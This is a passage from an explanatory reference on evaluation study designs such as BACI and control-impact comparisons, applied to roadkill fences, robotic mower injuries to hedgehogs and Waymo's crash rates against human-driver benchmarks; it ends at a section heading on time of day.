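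Road agencies fence stretches with bad records. *How Effective Is Road Mitigation at Reducing Road-Kill* (Rytwinski, Soanes and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 50 studies. In its 20 BACI comparisons for large mammals, the impact sites had 9.0 deaths or collisions per km per year before the change, against 5.9 at the control sites. Some of that gap is probably a real difference between the sites and some is probably chance, but the averages don't show how much is due to each. On the Trans-Canada Highway, chance can explain only a little, because the fenced stretches had well over 100 collisions before the fencing, and chance would rarely change a count that large by more than a fifth.

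### When the control sites change differently

In *Effectiveness of permanent drift fences in reducing roadkill risk of amphibians* (Pinto, Sillero and colleagues, 2024), control sites proved valuable because of wet weather. The team tested five concrete fences, 40 cm high and about 2 km long in total, on two roads in southern Portugal. On rainy autumn nights from 2015 to 2020, two observers drove the roads slowly and recorded 1,593 amphibians. They counted both live and dead animals, assuming that any amphibian on the road was at risk.

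Contractors built the fences in the spring of 2018, an unusually rainy year. The team's regression implies that observers found about 3.5 times as many amphibians on the control stretches that autumn as in 2015, and about half as many on the fenced stretches. A before-after comparison of the fenced stretches alone would therefore show a 50% reduction, while the comparison with the control stretches gives 86%, with a 95% interval from 65% to 94%. By 2020 the estimate had fallen to 66%. The team used a negative binomial model rather than a Poisson model to allow for overdispersion, because amphibian numbers vary widely from night to night.

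The regression also offers a partial test of parallel trends. There were no fences in 2016 and 2017, so if the trends were parallel, the gap between the two kinds of site should have stayed as it was in 2015. The ratios of ratios for those years were 1.5 and 1.4, neither significantly different from 1. But the interval for 2016 runs from 0.6 to 3.9, so the test could have missed a substantial difference in trends. Even with far more data, it would cover only the years before the fences, and the trends could diverge later.

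Whether trends are parallel also depends on whether researchers compare rates by subtracting or dividing. Suppose heavier traffic had raised collisions on the Canadian control road from 0.50 to 0.75 per km per year. Without a fence, the other road would have reached a rate of 1.57 if its collisions had risen by the same amount, or 1.98 if they had risen by the same percentage. Ratios usually make more sense for collisions, because more traffic or more elk should multiply the danger on a road rather than add a fixed number of collisions.

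The assumption also fails if something else changes only at the impact sites. Staff at Banff National Park drive stray animals off the fenced highway through wide gates and mend the fence when it breaks, and the researchers think this helps to explain why collisions fell further there than at Dead Man's Flats. The figure of 96% for the park therefore reflects the fence and this work together. A fence may also change how many carcasses people find. A wounded deer that would once have reached the forest may now die beside the road, where a crew will see it, so the study could slightly understate the fence's effect.

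### Animals that walk around the fence

A fence can also move deaths instead of preventing them. For example, two adjacent 1 km stretches of road might each have 10 animal deaths a year before one is fenced and the other is left as a control. The fence keeps eight of the 10 animals off its stretch, but four of those walk to the end of it and die on the control stretch. Deaths there rise to 14, and the ratio of ratios is (2 ÷ 10) ÷ (14 ÷ 10), or 0.14. The BACI estimate is therefore an 86% cut in deaths, although the fence has saved only four animals out of 10. This displacement distorts the estimate twice, because it removes deaths from the impact site and adds them to the control site.

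Researchers can reduce the problem by placing control sites well away from the fence and by counting the road just past the fence as part of the impact site. In Banff National Park, the control stretch was at least 3 km from any fence end. At Dead Man's Flats, the researchers included 1 km of road beyond the fence's eastern end in the impact stretch, but the control stretch began right after it.

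Of the 25 fence studies in the 2016 meta-analysis, only six counted deaths beyond the fence ends. Results that included those deaths averaged a 46% reduction in deaths, compared with 59% for the rest. The difference is in the expected direction, but the intervals overlap so much that it could be due to chance.

Pinto and colleagues looked for displacement using two groups of control stretches, one starting at the fence ends and the other 100 m further on. They chose 100 m partly because some species turn back after following a fence for about that distance. The two groups did not differ significantly, but the team calls the result inconclusive because numbers rose in both groups in 2018 and it had not counted animals using the tunnels under the road. Any displaced animals that reached the further group would also have made the fences look more effective than they were.

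### One road or many

Roedenbeck and colleagues trace the BACI design to work by Green in 1979. In its simplest form, a researcher measures one impact site and one control site, once before the change and once after it. Critics objected that any two sites diverge over time, even if nobody changes either of them. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues argued in 1986 for measuring both sites many times in each period, to learn how much the difference between them normally varies. Underwood argued in 1992 for using several sites. *Developing a new protocol for monitoring vegetation in limestone pavement* still lists a single impact site and too few control sites among the major criticisms of BACI studies, and recommends at least two controls.

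Many collisions at one site can't make up for having only one site. Suppose a fenced road has 100 collisions before and 50 after, and its control road has 100 in each period. The ratio of ratios is 0.5, and if chance variation in the counts were the only error, its 95% interval would be about 0.32 to 0.78. But roads also change for local reasons, such as a new housing estate or a herd that moves its winter range. If these typically shift each road's rate by about 30% between periods, the interval widens to about 0.20 to 1.3. Ten times as many collisions on the same two roads would narrow it only to about 0.22 to 1.2, because extra collisions reduce the chance error in the counts but don't average out the local shifts.

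If the original 350 collisions were spread over ten pairs of shorter roads, each fenced road would have about 10 collisions before fencing and five after. No single pair would show much, but the local shifts would partly cancel, and the interval for the average would be about 0.30 to 0.83. The Canadian study had hundreds of collisions but only two pairs of roads, whose results for hoofed animals were 96% and 75%. Those results are good evidence that these fences worked, but they give only a rough idea of what a fence would do on another highway. The number of sites and years a study needs depends on how rare the harm is.

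### How far off the simpler designs are

Roedenbeck and colleagues rank BACI designs highest, usually followed by before-after and then control-impact designs. The stronger designs tend to be less feasible. Roedenbeck and colleagues advise against planning a control-impact study in advance, because anyone who knows that a change is coming can also measure the sites beforehand. They accept a planned before-after study only where no suitable control sites exist.

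Choosing sites at random would improve on all of these designs, because the roads that get a fence would then not differ systematically from those that don't. Rytwinski, van der Ree and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental study designs to improve the evaluation of road mitigation measures*, describe one such trial on a 24 km stretch of road in Ontario with 20 culverts. Researchers randomly chose six culverts to cover with grates and four to fit with fences, and left the other ten unchanged. Road agencies may be reluctant to build something they expect to fail, so Rytwinski and colleagues propose building every crossing to the better design and then temporarily downgrading a few, chosen at random.

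Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, split the error in any estimate into design bias, modelling bias and statistical noise, and more data reduce only the noise.

The size of the design bias is harder to measure because it requires knowing the true effect. Christie, Simmons and Sutherland avoided this problem by using a simulation in *Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses*. According to *Widespread Underestimation of Drought Impacts on River Ecosystems*, before-after and control-impact studies got the direction of the simulated effect right 70% of the time, while BACI studies always did. The simpler designs also underestimated the size of the effect 55% of the time. Getting the direction right 70% of the time is poor, since guessing would be right half the time.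 BACI probably does worse in the field than in the simulation, because real control sites can drift in ways that a simulation leaves out.

The differences between designs are less clear in real data. The 2020 study analyzed 49 environmental datasets as if researchers had used one design or another, which gave about 1,000 comparisons. For about 30% of the outcomes, whether the effect was statistically significant depended on the design, but significant effects in opposite directions were very rare.

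Some BACI estimates were also very close to control-impact estimates. This happened when the researchers used covariance adjustment, a method that treats the count from before the change as one more predictor of the count afterwards. In simplified form, its estimate is:

effect = gap between the sites after − β × gap between the sites before

This is the difference of differences if β is 1 and the control-impact comparison if β is 0. Covariance adjustment estimates β from the data, and β is small when earlier counts are a poor guide to later ones. On the Canadian figures, with gaps measured between logarithms, a β of 0.5 would change the estimated cut from 80% to 67%. Covariance adjustment can allow for regression to the mean because it does not assume that a bad record will continue in full. However, it assumes that the researchers have measured everything else that sets the sites apart,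 while the difference of differences assumes parallel trends. Two teams with identical BACI data could therefore report different effects.

Christie and colleagues found that only 23% of 4,260 tests of conservation measures used a BACI or randomized design.

### What the road studies found

In the 2016 meta-analysis, Rytwinski and colleagues took 99 results from the 50 studies, most of them on mammals in North America. On average, measures to reduce roadkill cut it by about 40%, and fences, with or without crossing structures, cut it by 54%. For large mammals, the reduction was 83% with fences combined with underpasses or overpasses, 57% with animal detection systems, and 1% with reflectors, which are meant to scare deer with light from headlights. The percentages are approximate, because the team measured effects in standard deviations and converted them afterwards. They may also be somewhat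 high, because the team found signs that studies showing a benefit were more likely to be published in peer-reviewed journals. It found no such signs among reports and theses.

Studies with data from before the change found larger effects than control-impact studies did. Rytwinski and colleagues attribute this to agencies fencing the worst places. Their averages were 9.0 at the impact sites before fencing and 5.9 at the control sites, so a control-impact study would find no benefit from a fence that cut deaths by 35%. This probably explains much of the difference. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern by inflating the "before" figures, so the true effect may lie between the two sets of estimates.

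Study design can also make one measure look better than another. Fences alone cut roadkill by 86%, but fences with crossing structures cut it by only 51%. Giving animals a safe way across seems unlikely to make a fence less effective. Nearly half the results for the combination came from control-impact studies, but none of the results for fences alone did. The fences in the fence-only studies were also longer, averaging 11.4 km against 4.0 km. The meta-analysis had too few studies to separate the effects of study design and fence length.

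Weak study designs can be costly, as research on reflectors shows. Roedenbeck and colleagues cite a review of three studies of one brand of reflector, one using a BACI design and two using control-impact designs. The results contradicted each other, and state transportation agencies spent considerable sums repeating the research or installing unproven devices.

Newer deterrents have also given mixed results. *On the road chasing the elusive solution* (2026) describes a Czech trial of two devices, one combining light with sound and the other light with scent. The researchers monitored carcasses on seven stretches of road, 18.6 km in total, for 21 months before installing the devices and 18 months afterwards, and compared them with 88 km of control road. They found no statistically significant reduction in deaths. The control road mattered because the two periods contained different mixes of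 seasons, so a missing spring could have looked like a benefit in a simple before-after comparison.

*Olfactory repellents decrease the number of ungulate vehicle collisions on roads* reports a BACI study of scent repellents on 134 road sections, which researchers walked once a week. Collisions fell by up to 60%, mostly in the first seven weeks after installation. This may not conflict with the result of the trial on 18.6 km of road. If a deterrent cut deaths by 60% for seven weeks and then stopped working, the average cut over 18 months would be about 5%, which that trial could not detect. If one animal per km died each year on these roads, the treated stretches would have had about 28 deaths in 18 months without the devices, and only a cut of about half would have been statistically significant.

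## Robotic lawn mowers and hedgehogs

Robotic lawn mowers are battery-powered and usually run unattended, often at night, when European hedgehogs look for food on lawns. A collision can injure or kill the hedgehog. Hedgehog numbers are already falling in several western European countries. Researchers have studied the problem by running mowers into dead hedgehogs and by collecting rescue centers' records of injured ones. Nobody has yet worked out how many hedgehogs robotic mowers injure.

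### Collision tests with dead hedgehogs

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 robotic mower models on hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centers. They used four animals per model, ranging from a dependent juvenile under 200 g to an adult of 900 g or more. They placed each animal in three positions, for a total of 216 tests: on its side with its back to the mower, on its side with its belly to the mower, and upright facing the mower. The mower usually started 3 m away so that its blades were at full speed when it reached the hedgehog. The team sorted the outcomes into categories.

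| Category | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | The mower senses the hedgehog and turns away without touching it |
| 1 | The mower nudges the hedgehog and turns away |
| 2 | The mower flips or partly lifts the hedgehog, then turns away |
| 3 | The mower drives onto the hedgehog, but the blades do not break its skin |
| 4 | The mower drives onto the hedgehog and the blades injure it |

No mower reached category 0, not even those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. None detected the smallest hedgehogs. In 36 of the 54 tests on them, the mower passed over the animal with its blades too high to touch it. The team had raised the blades to their highest setting to keep the grass intact, so a lower setting might have caused injuries in some of these tests.

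Leaving those 36 tests aside, the mowers injured the hedgehog in 45 of 180 tests, or 25%, but the models differed widely. Honda's Miimo HRM 3000 injured it in eight of nine tests, while Honda's Miimo HRM 40 Live did not injure it in any of 12. Gardena's Sileno Life never exceeded category 2 in 10 tests, but if the tests were independent, no injuries in 10 would still be compatible with a true injury rate as high as 31%.

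Blade type seemed to explain much of the difference. Models with fixed blades injured the hedgehog in 27 of 50 tests, compared with 18 of 130 for models with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass. The effect is probably real but less certain than the team's significance tests suggest, because those tests treated repeated runs of the same mower as independent. Only five models had fixed blades, and three models accounted for 15 of the 18 injuries from pivoting blades. Front-wheel drive also looked safer, but every model with front-wheel drive had pivoting blades, so this comparison confounds drive type with blade type.

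In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) ran 19 mower models, some of them from the earlier trial, into hedgehogs weighing 250 to 600 g, placed in six positions. This time the analysis accounted for differences between models, and no technical feature had a clear effect, though only two of the 19 had fixed blades. Position made little difference, but the chance of injury rose with the hedgehog's height up to about 7 cm and then fell, perhaps because a taller animal triggers the mower's collision detection sooner.

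One mower turned away without touching the hedgehog, but the same model drove onto the animal when the team repeated the test. The team suspects that the mower had sensed something larger in the background the first time, such as the camera. Overall, models new to the tests did less damage.

### From a collision to a harm rate

Tests on dead hedgehogs cannot show how live ones react to a mower. In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) drove a bladeless mower toward 50 live hedgehogs, twice each, and stopped it half a meter short (a full meter for the first ten animals). The hedgehogs ran away in 15 of the 100 encounters. In 43, they stayed in the hunched posture the team had put them in. Only one curled up, although campaigners and city governments often cite curling up as the reason mowers are so dangerous. Some might have curled up on contact, which the experiment did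 not allow. Most of the animals were also hand-raised juveniles, which may behave differently from wild adults.

The number of injuries per hour of mowing is the product of three quantities:

injuries per hour = encounters per hour × chance that the hedgehog stays in the way × chance that a collision injures it

The tests on dead hedgehogs estimate the chance that a collision causes injury, and the live experiment gives a rough idea of how often a hedgehog stays put. The number of encounters is unknown, and Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that they could not comment on it. That number could easily matter more than the choice of mower model. A mower that injures 10% of the hedgehogs it hits but runs all night may do more harm than one that injures 80% but runs only at noon, when few hedgehogs are about.

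### The proposed safety test

The 2023 collision tests were partly a trial of a standard test that Rasmussen and colleagues want European regulators of electrical products to adopt. A mower would drive at a dummy hedgehog on a coconut mat from 3 m away, with two cameras recording. The test would use a small dummy, 7 cm high and under 400 g, and a large one, at least 10 cm high and over 600 g. Each dummy would undergo 60 trials: 20 with its snout toward the mower, 20 with it turned left and 20 with it turned right. A model that never went beyond category 2 could carry a label saying it is safe for hedgehogs. Any category 3 result would rule out the label, and any category 4 result would mean failure.

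The team chose the number of trials by simulation. Estimates of a model's injury rate became much more precise up to about 50 trials and improved slowly after that. Even so, a mower that injures one hedgehog in 100 would complete all 120 trials without an injury about 30% of the time, while a mower that injures one in 20 would almost never do so. The proposal also includes no dummy as small as the dependent young that every mower failed to detect in 2021.

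Germany still had no standard test in 2026, according to a motion in the Bundestag, the German parliament. The motion cites a test in which five models did not reliably avoid hedgehogs, and newer tests in which models combining cameras with laser sensors did much better. The results from 2021 and 2023 may therefore be too pessimistic about the best mowers now on sale. But older mowers will stay in use for years, so a field study would have to count harm from all the mowers people own.

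### Injured hedgehogs in German rescue centers

*Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) used reports collected through a closed Facebook group for people who had handled hedgehogs with cuts. Between June 2022 and October 2023, 71 reporters, most of them small rescue centers, submitted 370 cases, a few dating back as far as 2013. Vets or carers put down 115 hedgehogs, 60 died in care and 120 survived. The outcome for the other 75 was unknown or still undecided.

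The deaths make up 47% of all cases, which Berger rightly calls a minimum, and 59% of the 295 cases with a known outcome. Neither percentage is the death rate among all hedgehogs injured by mowers, because an animal reaches a rescue center only if someone finds it. As with roadkill, many die out of sight or disappear before anyone looks, while animals with slight cuts may recover without help. The true death rate could therefore be higher or lower.

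The records also don't show which machine caused each injury. Berger lists scythes, string trimmers and robotic mowers as possible causes. Five of the animals were nestlings, and some nestlings had been cut when a tool destroyed their nest, which seems more likely with a trimmer than a mower. About 9% of the animals were found from January to March, when lawns hardly grow, although some of their wounds may have dated from autumn.

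Comparing places or years is also difficult. North Rhine-Westphalia had 107 cases and Thuringia had none, but most of the larger participating centers were in the states with many cases, and several large centers elsewhere said they were too busy to take part. The number of cases in July to October was higher in 2023 than in 2022, which could reflect more injuries or wider awareness of the Facebook group.

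### The Sunday argument

German noise rules generally ban powered garden machines at night and on Sundays and public holidays, but robotic mowers are usually quiet enough to be allowed. Berger therefore compared the number of cuts to hedgehogs by day of the week, reasoning that an unusually high number on Sundays would point to robotic mowers.

Berger found no significant difference between days of the week, and so no significant Sunday peak, among either the fresh wounds (121 animals, *p* = 0.27) or the older ones (*p* = 0.89). But she argued that this also pointed to robotic mowers, because cuts should have dipped on Sundays if other machines were mainly responsible. In a press release from Leibniz-IZW, her research institute in Berlin, she called the lack of a pattern "a clear indication" that robotic mowers were often the cause.

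The records give the day someone found each hedgehog, which may be later than the day it was injured. About 60% had wounds that were more than 12 hours old, and some wounds had already healed. If trimmers caused all the cuts and nobody used one on a Sunday, no hedgehog would be injured on a Sunday. But if people found each animal on a random day of the following week, the finds would still be spread evenly over all seven days. The older wounds would therefore show no weekly pattern whether robotic mowers caused all of the injuries or none of them.

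The wounds counted as fresh are better evidence, but some may have been older. Berger judged most wounds from photographs and reports, and counted a wound as under 12 hours old if it had no visible maggots or dead tissue. Fly eggs take 8 to 12 hours to hatch even in ideal conditions, so on a cool weekend a cut from Saturday afternoon could be counted as fresh on Sunday. Berger also acknowledges that people spend more time in their gardens at weekends. If they are twice as likely to notice an injured hedgehog on a Sunday as on a weekday, that alone would hide a halving of the injuries.

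The test also had low statistical power. If robotic mowers caused half of the 121 fresh injuries, spread evenly over the week, and other tools caused the rest but never on a Sunday, Sunday would have about 9 injuries and every other day about 19. Berger's test would find a significant difference only about one time in three. The small sample can't be the whole explanation for the null result, though, because Sunday was one of the busier days for fresh finds.

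The legal premise does not hold everywhere either. Stadt München's *Umsetzung eines nächtlichen Fahrverbots für Mähroboter zum Schutz von Igeln* (2025), a paper for Munich's city council, explains that the city's noise ordinance limits noisy garden work to Monday through Saturday and already bars robotic mowers from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. Munich admits it can hardly check compliance. Neighbors may also use trimmers on Sundays despite the rule, and scythes are quiet enough that the rule doesn't cover them.

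The missing dip is weak evidence that robotic mowers cause some of the cuts, and it isn't enough to estimate what share. Rescue centers could improve the argument by using their other patients as a control group. Hedgehogs don't fall ill more often on particular days of the week, so if centers admit 40% more sick hedgehogs on Sundays than on other days, people notice roughly 40% more hedgehogs on Sundays. Dividing the number of cut hedgehogs by the number of sick ones for each weekday would remove most of this difference in noticing. But most German centers keep their records on paper, so the comparison would be laborious.

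Even a perfect weekday analysis could not give the rate of injuries per mower, per hour of mowing or per hedgehog. Nobody has counted the robotic mowers in German gardens or the hours they run, and Berger notes that Germany has no solid estimate of its hedgehog population. *Offener Verbändebrief* (2026), an open letter from a group of animal and nature organizations, puts road deaths at about half a million hedgehogs a year. The 370 cut hedgehogs can't be meaningfully compared with that figure, because they include only animals that someone found and reported, while the road figure is an estimate of all road deaths.

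### Night bans as a natural experiment

Night bans on robotic mowers in German cities are beginning to create the conditions for a before-after-control-impact (BACI) study. In October 2024, Cologne banned the mowers from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise (Stadt Köln leaflet). Mainz's ban dates from April 2025 (City of Mainz, *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force*, 2026). In June 2026, Braunschweig's council voted to ask for a ban (Stadt Braunschweig, *Einführung eines Nachtfahrverbots für Mähroboter zum Schutz des Europäischen Igels*, 2026).

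Researchers could count the hedgehogs with cuts that rescue centers admit from each city before and after its night ban, then divide the change by the change in cities without a ban. Because the bans began at different times, a city such as Braunschweig could serve as a control until its ban started. The size of the drop would also help to settle the question left open by the Sunday argument, since a night ban can prevent only the injuries that robotic mowers cause at night.

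Munich has no hedgehog ban, but its noise ordinance makes it a poor control. Karlsruhe, which decided against a ban, would be a better one. Stadt Erlangen's *AV Igelschutz* restricts brushcutters and ordinary mowers near shrubs as well as robotic mowers at night, so a fall in injuries there could come from either rule. Ban hours also differ between cities, and Stadt Schwerin's ban starts an hour before sunset.

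The effect might also be small. If robotic mowers at night cause 40% of the cuts and half of their owners obey the ban, injuries fall by 20%. But if publicity about the ban makes people look harder and find 25% more of the injured hedgehogs, the count would not change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and the ban would seem useless. Using sick hedgehogs as a second control would help only if the publicity increased finds of them by the same proportion. Half of Berger's reporters contributed no more than two animals each in 16 months, so researchers would have to pool data from many cities. They should also count daytime harm to other animals, because a night ban may move the mowing to the day.

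As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study. The closest is an inquiry Karlsruhe made to Cologne, described in Stadt Karlsruhe's *Sachstand Allgemeinverfügung zum Schutz von Igeln und anderen nachtaktiven Kleintieren vor Mährobotern* (2026). Cologne had no reported violations of its ban, and Karlsruhe, which had no ban, had no reports of injured hedgehogs.

Neither count of zero is strong evidence that the mowers caused no injuries. Munich's paper points out that owners are unlikely to report injuries from their own mowers, and the order for Bayreuth's night ban (Stadt Bayreuth, 2025) notes that injured hedgehogs hide and other animals eat the carcasses. Faced with the same lack of data, Bayreuth banned night mowing, while Munich decided that it could not prove a concrete enough danger to justify a ban.

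Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reports that the government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposed a night ban on robotic mowers in November 2026. One of its arguments was that it is better to punish actual harm to an animal, as existing law does, than merely risky behavior. But the existing law can be enforced only when someone notices the harm. The canton's parliament has not yet voted.

A smaller study could fill the largest gap without relying on people to find injured hedgehogs. With owners' permission, researchers could randomly assign mowers to run by day or by night, remove the blades as in the live experiment, and film the lawns. This would measure how many hedgehogs a mower encounters per hour and how many of those encounters a night ban would prevent.

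## Crash rates of driverless cars against human drivers

Waymo publishes the number of miles its driverless cars travel, so researchers can calculate the cars' crash rate per mile and compare it with that of human drivers in the same areas. This is a control-impact comparison, with the fleet as the impact group and human drivers as the controls. It is fair only if the driverless and human miles are alike in everything except the driver.

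Robotaxi trips differ from human driving in several ways. Passengers often take robotaxis to crowded districts late at night, where human drivers crash most per mile. A simple comparison can therefore underestimate the safety of robotaxis, just as control-impact studies underestimate the benefit of fences on the worst roads. Other differences make robotaxis look safer. Many of them drive with nobody inside who could be hurt, and they don't run in the heaviest rain or fog.

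### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo regularly updates a public comparison of its cars with human drivers. The figures through June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The main outcome is a crash that injures anyone, whether inside the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot. Waymo takes these crashes from the reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO). It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was legally parked, because police databases don't list vehicles in those situations.

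Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers need to count crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone outside its fleet has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. The error is easy to make because official summaries usually list crashes. In the US in 2022, police reported 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

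Waymo calculates the injury crash rate for human drivers by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported injury crashes by government estimates of the miles driven in the same counties. It excludes freeways for both human drivers and its own cars. It raises the human rate by nearly half to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

The last step is reweighting by where the fleet drives. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they developed at Waymo. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, worked out the human crash rate in each cell, and averaged those rates according to how much Waymo drives there:

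adjusted benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

In the hypothetical city from the start of this reference, human drivers hit 1.5 pedestrians per million miles in the suburbs and 9 in the center. Their citywide rate was 3, because they did 80% of their driving in the suburbs. A driverless fleet that split its miles evenly between the two areas would have an adjusted benchmark of 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 9, or 5.25. If the fleet hit 4 pedestrians per million miles, it would look worse than human drivers against the citywide rate but better against the adjusted benchmark.

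In San Francisco, reweighting raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. It raised the rate by 14% in Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. For serious injuries, it raised the human rate by 47% in San Francisco but hardly changed it in Los Angeles.

The human benchmark, adjusted for where the cars drive, also changes as a service grows. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a southwestern district with fewer crashes per mile than much of the city, so the adjusted benchmark was below the citywide average. It rose above that average as the cars moved into the northeast. A comparison with the citywide average would have made the fleet look too safe at first and too dangerous later, even if the software had never changed.

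Reweighting depends on the quality of the traffic data. The road-by-road estimates leave out many small local streets, so a cell full of them may be assigned too few human miles and therefore too high a human crash rate. A cell more than a kilometre across also averages a busy avenue with the quiet streets around it. Chen and colleagues expect coarse cells to make the adjustment too small.

Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an adjusted benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the total distance driven. The reduction varies widely by type of crash.

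| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |

For bystanders, the pedestrian and cyclist rows matter more than the total. The total also includes harm that human drivers do to themselves, such as the 72 expected single-vehicle crashes, and passengers hurt inside a Waymo. There were 7 pedestrian crashes against 93 expected. Allowing for chance, the rate ratio is between about 0.03 and 0.16, so chance is not a serious explanation for the gap. The benchmark could still be wrong, but it would have to be about 13 times too high for the cars to be no safer for pedestrians than human drivers.

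The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in all five areas, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco mostly because the human benchmark is higher in San Francisco.

### A second count of the same reports

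In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the same fleet with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They relied on Waymo's mileage and the companies' own crash descriptions, and two of them had earlier helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist for such studies. But they decided for themselves which crashes to count.

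The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known company's name on it.

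The team always classed an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. It judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 "maybe" reportable, and included both groups in its count. To check these judgments, it looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data and found them in 68% of the reportable incidents, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of the rest. The judgments therefore match police involvement reasonably well.

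Of those 159 incidents, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 incidents per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), nobody can calculate such a rate for the other companies because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
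|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Main outcome | Crashes that injure anyone | Crashes a reasonable person would report to police |
| Human drivers | Same counties, reweighted to where Waymo drives | Whole urban areas, not reweighted |
| Main result | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
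| San Francisco, main outcome | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Pedestrian crashes | 7, with 93 expected | 1, with about 4 expected |
| Cyclist crashes | 9, with 65 expected | 3, with about 2.5 expected |

The results for bystanders are much less certain than the overall result. The rate ratio is 0.24 for pedestrians (95% interval 0.03 to 1.69), 1.19 for cyclists (0.38 to 3.69), and 0.40 for motorcyclists (0.06 to 2.81). Each interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The three groups combined had 5 crashes against about 9.3 expected, a rate ratio of 0.54, but the interval of about 0.18 to 1.3 still includes 1.

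The numbers are also sensitive to individual judgments. Across all companies, the team found 39 incidents involving pedestrians and judged only six possibly reportable. Counting one more Waymo pedestrian incident would have doubled the pedestrian rate ratio.

### Why the two results differ

Much of the gap between Waymo's 82% and Teoh and colleagues' 68% comes from which crashes they counted. When Teoh and colleagues looked only at injury crashes, they found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo. Driverless cars seem to reduce injuries more than minor damage, partly because many of their remaining crashes are mild ones in which another driver hits them from behind.

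The difference in period probably matters less, although the fleet changed a great deal. Waymo's fleet had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, and more than half of its total comes from the nine months after that. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, as saying that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates. Waymo replies, correctly, that splitting the miles reduces statistical power, but pooling them hides short-lived faults. The fleet now drives about 16 million miles a month. A bad update that doubled its injury rate for one month would add about 11 crashes to the total of 182 and raise the overall rate ratio only from 0.18 to 0.19.

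The difference in adjustment explains much of the disagreement about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo was not carrying passengers at the time. Human drivers there had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles. Chen and colleagues' figure for San Francisco county alone in 2022 was 5.86 before reweighting and 8.08 after. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is 35% below the first benchmark, 73% below the second and 81% below the third.

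Missing records in California also lower the human rate. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying its comparison of all police-reported crashes partly because California's data systematically miss crashes that only damage property. Figures from Teoh and colleagues fit that explanation, since 53% of the recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. If police records miss many minor crashes, driverless cars look worse than they are. Injury crashes should be less affected, and for those the team's figures show Waymo's rate 76% below that of human drivers in San Francisco.

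The choice of benchmark matters even more for bystanders. Waymo's cars had similar rates of pedestrian crashes in the two studies, with 1 in 50 million miles and 7 in 271 million. But Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers would have about 4 such crashes in 50 million miles, while Waymo estimates about 17. Part of the difference is Waymo's correction for unreported injuries. Most of the rest is probably location, since a robotaxi spends far more of its time among pedestrians than the average car in greater Los Angeles or Phoenix does. The cyclist rate ratio of 1.19 therefore probably comes from a benchmark that is too low, and it isn't good evidence that the cars are worse for cyclists.

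Reweighting by city alone would have changed Teoh and colleagues' estimate very little. They pooled all human miles, so Phoenix and Los Angeles make up most of their benchmark, while San Francisco accounts for a third of Waymo's miles. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there lowers the expected number of crashes from about 203 to 192, and the estimated reduction in crashes from 68% to 67%. The large differences in risk are within urban areas, which is why Chen and colleagues used small cells.

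### Time of day

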